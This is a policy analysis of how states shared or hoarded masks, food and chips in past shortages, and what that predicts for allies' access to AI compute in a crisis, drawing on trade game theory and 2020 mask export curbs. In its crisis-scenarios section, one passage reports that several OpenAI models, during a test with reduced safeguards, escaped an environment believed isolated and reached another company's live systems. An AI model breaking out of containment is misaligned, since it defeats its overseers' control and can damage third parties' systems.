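# Hoarding and sharing in past shortages, and what they predict for AI compute in a crisis

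## The question, and who controls AI compute

AI compute is the chips, memory, data centres and electric power used to train and run artificial intelligence models, including capacity that users rent remotely. A few states have legal power over most of the world's supply, and several of their closest allies have little of their own. If compute became both critical and scarce in an emergency, would the states that control it share it with those allies?

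No government has yet had to make that choice in a sudden, severe compute shortage, so most of the evidence comes from other goods. When masks, vaccines, semiconductors, food or fuel ran short, governments sometimes shared, but they often turned to supply nationalism, using their power over a scarce good to serve their own population first at other countries' expense. How well this evidence applies to compute depends partly on what compute physically is and who can stop it from moving.

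### What compute consists of

The core component is the accelerator, a chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell or Google's TPU that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. An accelerator is only useful if data reaches it quickly enough, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, beside the processor. Data centres house thousands of accelerators together, with networking, cooling and a great deal of electricity. One accelerator at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

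Developers need compute for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through it, often for weeks, and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, and every question or task takes more computing. A country that lost its training capacity would fall behind over months, while a loss of inference would immediately deprive its banks and security teams of a tool they rely on.

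Most users of AI don't own the chips it runs on. Even the companies that build the most advanced models mostly run them on other firms' chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent capacity from cloud companies and reach it over a network. A ministry in Copenhagen can use a model that runs in Virginia, and it can lose access to that model even if no shipment is stopped at a border.

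AI chips also last, unlike masks and vaccine doses. Epoch AI found that, for leading accelerators, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A halt in deliveries would therefore affect an ally with chips on its own soil gradually, while an ally that rents compute could lose all of it in a day.

### Who has power over each stage

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) argues that compute is easier for governments to control than algorithms or know-how because it is physical and has a narrow, specialised supply chain. Several stages of that chain are chokepoints, which few firms or countries control and others cannot soon replace.

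AI chip production starts with design, mostly by American companies. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all accelerators sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, designed most of the rest. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designing an advanced chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files. Factories elsewhere use those files to make the chips. The US government still licenses the sale of the finished chips, and has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since October 2022.

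Fabrication begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The unsigned web page *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* is a weak source, but it has the best itemised list of supplies shipped from Japan to Taiwan: wafers from Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) from TOK and JSR, and packaging substrates from Ajinomoto and Ibiden. The Japanese government has jurisdiction over those shipments. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto the wafer, so those machines fall under Dutch export law.

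Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, under Taiwanese jurisdiction, although it now also produces four-nanometre chips in Arizona. The high-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI calculated that the four big American chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, so there is little of either to divert from other industries.

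The cloud and internet companies that buy the chips are at the far end of the supply chain. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A firm's headquarters and its factories are often under different governments. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain and Swiss territory to one. It links Vietnamese firms to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov note that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. An American-owned data centre in Ireland is subject to both Irish and American law, and in an emergency the two governments could give its owner opposite orders.

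This also means that a supplier state, one with legal power over a scarce input, can be a dependent state at another stage, where it must get what it needs from abroad. South Korea is the clearest case. It makes much of the memory in the world's accelerators, yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists it with Australia and Italy among US allies that have no major publicly known AI chip concentrations in operation. Seoul could in principle use its memory supply to bargain, but this leverage is slow. If it withheld memory, American firms would get fewer new chips some months later, whereas Washington could have remote access to compute cut off within days.

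### Where the compute sits

All figures for national shares are estimates, and they count different things. The most familiar numbers come from the dataset of 500 large systems built for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI has published the shares by country as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a newer approach that uses customs records. This approach works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by the buyer's nationality, wherever the chips are.

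| What the analysts counted | Period | United States | China | European Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | no figure | Epoch AI |
| High-performance AI compute, by location | 2025 | about 75% | no figure | under 5% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Compute acquired, from customs and production data | since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | no figure | Epoch AI |
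| Newly acquired compute, same method | first half of 2026 | 78% | no figure | no figure | 何 |
| Compute owned by a country's firms | end of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners only) | just over 5% | no figure | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |

The American share varies little between methods, while China's varies more and is probably too low, since most of the known errors understate it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems in an opaque sector. The ownership count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median estimate of about 3% of the world's stock (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). Even on the estimate most favourable to China, it has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. *Sovereign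 by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries together account for about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems.

The evidence for Europe's figure is thinner, but nothing suggests a much larger one. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to contain less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. European governments also could not build new data centres fast enough to close the gap during an emergency. The same paper estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The capacity Europe would need to catch up also keeps growing, because the amount chipmakers add each quarter doubles about every nine months, according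 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Sharing, hoarding and refusing

People often use "hoarding" for anything a supplier state does that leaves an ally short. It helps to separate five kinds of conduct.

- Sharing means letting another state have part of a scarce supply that home users also want. The United States would be sharing if, during a wave of cyberattacks, it had its cloud companies reserve capacity for Danish hospitals.
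- Hoarding means acquiring or holding more than current need, as insurance against later shortage. A defence ministry that rents 50,000 accelerators for a year and leaves most of them idle is hoarding.
- Domestic priority means that home buyers come first, without an outright ban on exports. Washington would be applying it if it let Nvidia ship accelerators abroad only after the company had filled its American orders. The worry behind such a rule is a live one. A US rule of January 2026 opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, up to a million chips by the estimate in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which set out to assess whether making them would divert chips from American customers.
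- Reneging means failing to deliver what a contract, treaty or public promise committed a state or its firms to supply. If the Dutch government had paid for a year of cloud capacity and Washington ordered the provider to give those chips to an American agency, that would be reneging.
- Security denial means withholding a good because of what the recipient might do with it or pass on. American chip curbs that affect Malaysia are of this kind, since they aim to stop re-exports to China. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for the names of chip importers so that his officials could enforce the rules, as reported in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

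A dependent state that loses access needs to know why the supplier refused, because the remedies differ. If the supplier's stock of chips doubled, a government that had refused because its own users were short could now sell, but one that feared diversion to China would still refuse, perhaps more firmly. Evidence about the recipient, such as customer records, inspections, or technology that verifies where a chip is, could change that government's mind.

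The two motives also affect different countries. In a shortage, even the most trusted ally competes with home users as much as any other country does, so friendship offers limited protection. Security denial should spare trusted allies, but it does not always do so. In June 2026 a US licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from everyone, including allied governments. Governments can also have both motives at once. CNAS opposes chip sales to China on the grounds that each chip sold is one fewer for American and allied firms and that Beijing could use it against American interests. The history of masks and vaccines can supply a base rate (how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases) for refusals caused by shortage, but it is much less useful for forecasting refusals caused by security fears.

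### A long shortage and a crisis

Chips are already in short supply, and so is memory. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its advanced production was about three times what the company could make, CNAS reports, and customers have booked its newest production lines through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. One sign of the shortage is that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although computing usually gets cheaper as newer chips arrive.

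This shortage is chronic, and prices, contracts and waiting lists mostly determine who gets what. When uncertainty created by government policy stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia itself decided to move its production slots at TSMC to a newer chip for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders. Scarcity alone is also not a sufficient reason to keep chips at home. CNAS calls current allocation "zero-sum" but still wants the United States to export aggressively to allies, partly because American companies need data-centre capacity abroad.

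In a crisis, unlike in the chronic shortage, need jumps or supply collapses within days or weeks, going without does grave harm, and governments start to decide who gets what. The chronic shortage would make any crisis worse because it leaves so little spare compute. Nobody can build a chip factory in time, so most of the compute for an emergency would have to come from someone already using it.

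At least four kinds of AI-related crisis could force such decisions. A war, a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. A mass cyberattack could cause a surge in the need for compute, if every country wanted AI models to find and repair flaws in its software at the same time. In a race for a decisive capability, governments would divert compute to building a far more powerful AI system, believing that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. A dangerous model incident, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, could lead governments to shut off access to that model and others like it.

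A Taiwan shock and a surge in cyber defence would both be ordinary shortages, and they are the closest to the cases of masks and vaccines. Existing data centres would keep running after a Taiwan shock, so the first fights would be over deliveries, while a cyber emergency would make governments compete for inference capacity immediately. A dangerous incident would bring security denial even if chips were plentiful. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a small incident of this kind, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test with reduced safeguards, several of OpenAI's models got out of what the company believed was an isolated environment and reached the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The race is the hardest to compare with past shortages of masks, grain or oil. A supplier state with enough compute for its own needs might still refuse an ally it trusted completely, because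 the ally could win the race.

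## Theory: why governments restrict exports and break supply promises

Economists have studied export restrictions mostly in food markets, where governments impose them repeatedly. The usual motive there is price insulation, which means keeping domestic prices from rising when world prices jump. Game theorists and political scientists have studied when states keep promises to share and when they deliberately cut others off.

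### How one restriction leads to the next

A country might grow 100 million tonnes of wheat, use 60 million and export 40 million. If a drought elsewhere drives up the world price, its farmers will want to sell abroad. If the government then bans exports, the 40 million tonnes stay on the home market and the home price falls. Foreign buyers have 40 million fewer tonnes to buy, so the world price rises further. An export tax has the same effects, but weaker, because a farmer who must pay $50 on every tonne sold abroad will accept up to $50 less at home.

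Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, show that export restrictions benefit consumers in the exporting country at the expense of its farmers. Exporting countries as a group can gain from a moderate export tax, because foreigners pay more for what is still exported, but the waste from distorted prices grows with the square of the tax. Importing countries lose, and they tend to push the price up further by cutting import tariffs, which lets their consumers bid more for the same grain. If exporters and importers all try to block the whole price rise, domestic prices end up where they would have been without intervention, and importers pay exporters more for the same quantity. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better once everyone is standing but anyone who stays seated sees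 worse.

*Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy* (Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, 2016) traces export restrictions to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In its model, a government leaves trade alone until the world price passes the level consumers are used to. Above that level, it sets an export tax equal to the whole gap, which keeps the home price steady. If the world price goes very high, the government compensates consumers only in part. *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it* (Heerman and Wessel, 2026) notes that restrictions also preserve home supplies without much public spending, unlike stockpiles or new factories.

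Insulation makes a shortage worse for everyone else, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose world supply of some good falls by 10%, and the elasticity of demand is -0.2, meaning that a 10% rise in price makes buyers use 2% less. The price has to rise by about 50% to get buyers to use 10% less. Now suppose countries that consume half the supply hold their own use fixed. The remaining countries have to cut their use by 20% to absorb the entire shortfall, and the price they face rises by about 100%.

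The example assumes that the remaining supply is fixed, so nobody releases stocks or produces more when the price rises, and that buyers in all countries respond equally to price. It also uses a linear approximation, which is poor for changes this large. If the elasticity stayed at -0.2 at every price, the two price rises would be about 69% and 205%, so the linear approximation understates the harm.

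Martin and Anderson show that, in the linear case, if countries let through an average of half of any change in the world price to their domestic markets, a shock moves the world price twice as far as it would with open borders. If they let through only 15%, it moves 6.7 times as far. Earlier research found that countries let through close to half for rice and wheat. Martin and Anderson estimate that this insulation accounted for 45% of the rise in rice prices in 2006–08.

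The same arithmetic is worrying for compute, because American buyers took roughly three-quarters of newly acquired compute in early 2026. If they kept their purchases fixed while total chip deliveries fell by 10%, buyers in the rest of the world would receive 40% fewer chips. A domestic priority rule, or American firms' existing contracts, could cause this without an export ban.

Giordani and his co-authors add that each country's restriction raises the world price, which pushes other countries to restrict as well. They call this the multiplier effect. Suppose the world price rises by 50 cents whenever all exporters raise their export tax by $1. A shock lifts the world price $1 above what consumers are used to, and every exporter adds a $1 tax. That raises the world price by another 50 cents, so each exporter adds 50 cents more, which raises the price by another 25 cents, and so on until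 the tax reaches $2. The multiplier is 1/(1 − η), where η is the rise in the world price for each extra dollar of tax. It is 2 in this example, where η is 0.5, and would be 4 if η were 0.75. If every exporter and importer fully insulated its consumers from the price rise, the multiplier would be infinite, because no consumers would face a higher price and use less.

In this example, only the first dollar of tax was a response to the shock itself, and the rest was a response to other governments. Giordani and colleagues found this pattern in monthly data on 33 food products from 2008 to 2011. A government was more likely to restrict trade in a product when others had already done so. They also note that countries differ in how high a price they will tolerate, and that this chain reaction is weaker when fewer of them reach their limit at the same time.

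For AI chips, the chain of export restrictions would probably be short, since there aren't dozens of accelerator exporters to copy each other. But restrictions on inputs could still extend it. Heerman and Wessel report that China banned exports of helium, which chip factories need, after the Strait of Hormuz closed again in July 2026. A Korean restriction on memory or a Japanese one on photoresists would give Washington a reason to keep more of the accelerators already built, even though it would not immediately raise the price of a finished accelerator.

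### Why a promise can hold for years and then fail

So far each government has looked only at its own market. Allies also make promises to each other, and breaking one has a cost later. The standard model of this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states each control something that the other needs, and in every period each can share or withhold. Four payoffs describe what a state gets:

- T, the temptation, if it withholds while its partner shares
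- R, the reward, if both share
- P, the punishment, if both withhold
- S, if it shares while its partner withholds

The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. A state does better in that period by withholding, whatever its partner does, but both states do worse if both withhold than if both share.

Repetition can make cooperation possible if the states care enough about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures how much they care. It is the value today of a payoff one period from now, as a fraction of the same payoff received today. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also treats δ as the probability that the relationship continues for another period, which is a useful interpretation for alliances.

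Suppose that the threat behind the promise is as harsh as possible: after a single breach, neither state ever shares again. A state that withholds gains T − R once. It then loses R − P in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) today. Sharing holds when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a crisis raises T to 9 because the scarce good has become much more valuable at home, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A single period with T at 9 is enough to raise the threshold this much, since the later losses are the same as before.

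A government with a discount factor of 0.6 will keep its promise through any number of calm years and break it in the first serious crisis, even though its preferences haven't changed. After watching it comply every year, its partner will have learned only that its discount factor is at least 0.5. A long record of smooth deliveries in normal times is therefore weak evidence of what a government will do in an emergency. Past emergencies are much more informative, even if there are few of them.

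Gouel (2014), in *Trade policy coordination and food price volatility*, applied this reasoning to export restrictions. His critical discount factor is the same fraction as above: the short-run gain from restricting, divided by that gain plus the long-run benefit of cooperation in each period. In one illustrative simulation, free trade survived every shock only if the discount factor was at least 0.72. But food prices spike more than they slump, and when he included this asymmetry, a discount factor of 0.8 kept the importing country cooperating at all times but not the exporting country. Gouel suggests that exporters may avoid negotiating limits on restrictions because they know they couldn't keep to them. He also warns against reading the discount factor as a market interest rate, because it reflects how much policymakers value the future, and they may not look much past the next election.

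Unlike the simple version, his model allows for an outcome between full sharing and collapse. When the temptation to restrict exports is too great for free trade to last, the two countries can still agree on a limited restriction for bad periods, small enough to be better than a trade war but large enough that the exporter has no reason to break the agreement. For compute, this suggests that an ally might do better with a guarantee of, say, 60% of its normal capacity in an emergency than with a guarantee of all of it, because the exporter is more likely to keep the smaller promise.

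Two features of AI make the threshold harder to meet. One is a possible race for a decisive capability. If a government believes that the winner will no longer need its partners, the future loss R − P shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards 1, so even a very patient government may break its promise. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a related problem in games of fixed length, where a player who breaks a promise loses R − P only in the periods that remain, which are few near the end.

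The other is unequal dependence. The model gives both states the same payoffs, but the United States would lose far less than Denmark if the two stopped sharing compute. Raising P for the stronger state from 1 to 2.5 raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 in calm times, and from 0.75 to 0.92 in the crisis. A dependent state also has to be able to carry out its threat. Gouel cites Cardwell and Kerr's objection that restrictions usually end before a trade dispute can be settled, and that the injured country often buys and sells too little to retaliate. This seems right for food, but allies can also retaliate outside the restricted market. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory, and many allies provide military bases or intelligence. It is doubtful that their governments would use these against Washington during a shared emergency.

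### Hoarding out of fear of hoarding

Much hoarding happens because states fear that others will hoard first. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state wants to withhold even if it is certain that its partner will share. During a wave of cyberattacks, for example, France and Germany might each have rented enough computing capacity for their own needs and have no wish to take any from the other. But if each suspects that the other is about to book all the remaining capacity, each has a reason to book it first.

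This is an assurance game, in which sharing is the best choice as long as the others share, and states hoard only because they expect others to. R is now larger than T. Suppose R = 5, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. A state should then share if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its partner will. If a crisis makes it disastrous to be the only one who shared, so that S drops to -4, the state needs to be at least 75% sure. Sharing depended on patience in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it depends on each state's confidence that the other will share, so a rumour can lead two governments to hoard even though both prefer to share.

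The multiplier effect partly resembles an assurance game, since later rounds of restrictions respond only to what other governments have done. But in the model of Giordani and colleagues, governments insulate after a large shock even if nobody else does, and there is only one equilibrium, whereas an assurance game has a good one and a bad one. Real shortages probably involve both problems, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of each is present. This matters because the same remedy can work well for one and badly for the other.

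**Stocks.** A reserve lowers the temptation to withhold (T), because a state with plenty needs the next shipment less. It also weakens the reason to share, because losing the partner does less harm (P rises). If a reserve cuts T from 9 to 5 and raises P only from 1 to 1.5, the threshold for cooperation falls from 0.75 to 0.57. If it cuts T only to 7 and raises P to 2, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the state becomes a less reliable ally. Stocks help more clearly in an assurance game, because being the only one to share is no longer a disaster. Timing matters in both games. Buying in calm years builds a reserve, but the same purchase in the first week of a crisis is hoarding and may lead everyone else to hoard.

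**Transparency.** Knowing who holds what can be enough to solve an assurance game. This was the idea behind the Agricultural Market Information System, which G20 agriculture ministers set up after the food crises of 2007–08 and 2010. Heerman and Wessel describe it as a way to make governments less likely to respond to uncertainty with restrictions and hoarding. Information helps less in a prisoner's dilemma. It exposes breaches, which makes punishment possible, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to break the agreement, and an honest count may show that the shortage is worse than people thought. A count of chips also can't show how patient a government is, and allies face that uncertainty whenever a new government takes office. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) examines when the threat of permanent punishment can still support cooperation if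 neither player knows the other's discount factor, the measure of patience in these games.

Mutual dependence makes cooperation easier to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. If each state would suffer badly from the end of cooperation, there is a large gap between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection (R − P). In an assurance game, dependence helps by giving each side a reason to believe that the other will cooperate. The dependence has to run both ways, and a cutoff has to hurt quickly enough to matter. South Korea's leverage through memory chips is weak on the second point.

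A trusted promise of supply can also reduce the need for stockpiles. The US Federal Reserve has swap lines, under which it supplies dollars to foreign central banks when dollars are short. Heerman and Wessel point out that countries that trust these lines need smaller dollar reserves. An equivalent for compute would be capacity that an ally had the right to use in an emergency. Heerman and Wessel stress that governments can easily make such commitments but struggle to make them credible, and they recommend terms that leave a government worse off if it breaks its commitment.

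### Chokepoints used for coercion

All of these models start from a shortage, but a state can also cut others off when supply is plentiful, to coerce them. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains how global trade came to make this possible. Firms and banks prefer to connect through whichever hub most others already use, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, though nobody designed them as weapons. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

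They argue that, besides its position in the network, the state needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub. They compare SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, with the internet. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, and the United States and its European allies had the legal power to exclude a country's banks from it if they agreed to do so. American companies also dominated the internet, and American agencies collected huge amounts of information from them, but Washington had no legal power to order those companies to cut another country off.

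AI compute seems to meet both conditions today. Five American companies own most of it, and the licensing order of June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide, suggests that the US government also has the legal means to control it. Farrell and Newman would expect states that share control of a chokepoint, as the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea do in chipmaking, to have to coordinate. They would expect much less coercion over oil, because it has so many sellers that no single point controls the market.

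The theory is mainly about adversaries, but it also applies to allies. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including European ones, and European governments protested. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, lists several reasons officials might restrict AI inputs, only some of which concern military rivals. Officials may want to influence another government's behaviour, or they may face pressure from domestic firms that want weaker foreign competitors.

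This kind of coercion may become less effective with use. Farrell and Newman argue that the more often a state exploits a hub, the more reason others have to build a way around it. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its American suppliers, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips in general. Farrell and Newman agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that the system would be most likely to change if American allies left it, since allies already control some important hubs and could credibly set up others. Food importers have reacted similarly to restrictions. Gouel attributes many Asian governments' expensive efforts to grow their own staples largely to their experience in the crisis of 1972–73.

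The threat that other states will leave a network is a weaker deterrent because leaving takes years. Farrell and Newman say that states stay locked in until staying does them more harm than good, and a European country that decided to replace American cloud capacity would need about three years to open one large data centre. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.75 would weigh a loss three years away at about 42% of its full size. It might take that loss seriously in a long trade dispute but give it very little weight in the second week of a war.

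### What the theories predict

These accounts disagree about things that can be observed, and past shortages offer a way to choose between them.

| Theory | Who restricts | How soon | For how long | Are allies spared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price insulation and the multiplier | Exporters whose own consumers face a painful price rise | After prices jump, then in waves as others act | Until the world price falls | No, since allied buyers drain home supply like any others |
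| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Governments with a large immediate gain and a short horizon | When the shortage is at its worst | The breach may be brief, but cooperation stays broken | Only those that can retaliate |
| Assurance game | Any state that doubts the others, even one with enough | Early, on rumours or the first foreign restriction | Until someone restores confidence | Yes, if their promises are believable |
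| Weaponised interdependence | Only states with power over a hub and laws to use it | At any time, with or without a shortage | Until the target gives way or finds an alternative | Usually, unless they trade with the target or are the target |

The theories differ most over which governments impose restrictions. In Giordani and colleagues' food data, poorer countries were more likely to intervene, probably because they had fewer other ways to protect consumers. Aaronson finds that in AI, by contrast, the governments pursuing nationalist policies tend to be rich and already strong in the technology. Her finding fits explanations based on coercion and rivalry better than those based on insulation, but most of her cases come from a period without an acute emergency, so they don't show what rich countries do when something they need suddenly runs short.

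The timing of an export restriction can show whether a government acted out of fear or need. A government that restricts exports while its warehouses are full and before prices have moved much is probably reacting to what it expects others to do, and early reassurance could have stopped it. Reassurance would have achieved little if the government waited until hospitals or factories at home were going without.

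Exemptions for allies are the most useful evidence for a dependent state. A government trying to hold down the home price has a strong reason to refuse them, because exempted goods leave the home market and the ally can resell them to anyone. So if supplier states in past shortages regularly exempted their allies, they had a stronger motive than keeping home prices down, and an ally of the United States could reasonably hope for the same treatment over compute. If they exempted only the allies that could retaliate, Denmark or Australia should ask how much the supplier would lose, and how quickly, by cutting them off.

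## Masks and medical equipment in 2020

In March 2020, France and Germany stopped masks from reaching other members of the European Union, although EU rules promise free trade among them. A month later, the US government asked an American company to stop supplying masks to Canada and Latin America. Both disputes eased within weeks, and an ally that depends on American compute can learn most from how they eased.

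### Three weeks in March

France acted first, requisitioning stocks of FFP2 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, from 3 March until 31 May. The French Ministry of Health's *Décret no 2020-190 du 3 mars 2020 relatif aux réquisitions nécessaires* (2020) was meant to give health workers and patients priority access. In a note of 6 March, the French Ministry of Health (2020) explained that the state would not physically collect every mask, but that it alone would decide who received them and could take European solidarity into account. The ministry also told producers and distributors to fill only health-care orders. The policy formally set domestic priorities, but to a foreign hospital waiting for a shipment it would have looked much like an export ban.

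Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits on 4 March, with exceptions for cases such as international aid missions, according to Dawn's *Germany bans export of medical protection gear* (2020). A revised order issued by the economy ministry (BMWi) on 12 March, *Anordnung von Beschränkungen im Außenwirtschaftsverkehr mit bestimmten Gütern* (2020), prohibited shipments to other EU members as well as exports beyond the EU. Internal emails from BMWi (2020) show that officials added an exemption for deliveries within a corporate group after a state secretary had spoken to trade associations. As worded, the exemption made it easier for a German manufacturer to supply its own factory in Italy than an Italian hospital.

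The best-known blocked delivery belonged to Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical company with a warehouse in Lyon. On 5 March, French authorities seized about four million masks there that were meant for Spain and Italy. The company's chief executive called this "extremely disturbing" and said that new supplies would travel through Belgium instead, according to Daily Sabah's *France seizes millions of masks, gloves intended for Spain and Italy*. The Olive Press' *France forced to return face masks it confiscated from Spain* (2020) reports that France gave way after 15 days of intense Swedish pressure. In *French export ban for face masks lifted*, Mölnlycke also credited the Swedish prime minister, Stefan Löfven. Italy, then the centre of the epidemic in Europe, therefore got its masks partly because their owner was Swedish and the Swedish government took up the case.

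Italy also lost masks in what looks more like a mistake. Czech authorities seized masks from people they described as traffickers, and some of the masks turned out to be a Chinese donation to Italy. By 23 March, the Czech Republic had sent 110,000 replacements by bus, according to Medical Xpress' *Czechs send Italy replacements for seized masks* (2020).

On 13 March the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the French and German limits undermined the single market. Germany agreed the next day to amend its decree, according to Reuters' *Germany, under EU pressure, amends decree on exports of protective equipment* (2020). That same day the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020), which required anyone exporting protective equipment from the EU to get authorisation from a member state from 15 March. Germany repealed its national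 order on 19 March, which Lester (2020), in *Germany lifts export ban on medical protective equipment*, links directly to the new EU rule. France kept its requisition but loosened it for imports. From 20 March companies could buy masks abroad without losing them to the state, but they had to declare purchases above five million in three months, and the state could still take those, as Medef Lyon-Rhône told local employers in *Masques chirurgicaux et masques de protection respiratoire* (2020).

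Sharing among EU members therefore recovered at the same time as the EU closed its outer border. Neighbours outside the EU had to ask for exemptions. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland got theirs on 19 March, because the European Commission accepted that their markets and supply chains were closely integrated with the EU's. Several Balkan countries had to wait until April. Serbia's president was furious and turned to China, calling Xi Jinping a "friend and brother". If Washington ever restricts compute, it will matter a great deal to Denmark or Australia whether the restrictions apply to every other country or exempt a group of allies.

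### Was there a good case for the restrictions?

Many people were trying to get masks before hospitals could. Thieves took 12,000 surgical masks from a hospital in Montpellier, one of several cases in The Connexion's *Covid-19 France*. The European Commission argued that only four member states (the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Poland) made masks in quantity, and that stocks and production together would not meet the EU's needs. Some traditional suppliers outside the EU had already restricted exports, so without controls of its own, the EU could have lost masks with no imports to replace them. The Commission put its export controls into force on the day they were published to prevent what it called "speculative depletion of stocks". Even EUIdeas' *Learning from trade policy responses in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), which doubts the value of export controls, accepts that governments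 can't leave the allocation of critical supplies to the market in such an emergency.

This is a strong argument for controlling who gets masks, but a weaker one for doing so by nationality. A rule that put hospitals first anywhere in the EU would have stopped speculators just as well. The restrictions also came partly from fear of future need. In remarks published in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *COVID-19*, von der Leyen defended the EU scheme by saying that other countries would need the equipment "in a few weeks". Early reassurance might have helped at that stage, if anyone had been able to give it.

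In *Tackling COVID-19 Together* (2020), the economist Simon Evenett made the fullest case against export curbs. He argues that they discourage producers from investing in new capacity, make it more expensive for governments to persuade them to do so, damage trust between allies, and help nationalists abroad who want to buy only domestic goods. He suggests that governments instead guarantee a minimum price for a fixed quantity of supplies. Governments did receive offers of supplies. An importer told Mediapart that in early March he had offered French health officials 20 million FFP2 masks a month and never received a reply.

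The EU regulation covered goggles, face shields, masks, protective garments and gloves, but not ventilators, so Evenett overstates its effect when he writes that the EU scheme had put half of the world's ventilator producers beyond the reach of buyers in emerging markets. His argument about investment also seems weaker for a rule due to lapse after six weeks than for a permanent one, though producers could not be sure that it would lapse. The Commission followed it with another rule in April, and controls ended on 25 May, according to Global Trade Alert's *EU*.

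### 3M, Canada and Latin America

On 2 April President Trump used the Defense Production Act against 3M, the American maker of N95 respirators. The 1950 law lets the federal government put its own orders ahead of those from a firm's other customers. The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company* directed officials to acquire as many respirators from 3M and its affiliates as they thought appropriate. It contained nothing about exports. The administration separately asked 3M to stop supplying Canada and Latin America from its American factories, a request that 3M made public.

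3M (2020) objected the next day. It said it was a critical supplier to health workers in both places, so stopping would have "significant humanitarian implications". It warned that other countries would probably retaliate, which could leave the United States with fewer respirators overall. Retaliation was a practical concern because 3M had just secured China's approval to ship 10 million N95s from its factories there to the United States. Trump had already tweeted that the company would "have a big price to pay", according to the Southeast Missourian's *3M fires back at Trump over order to produce more face masks*.

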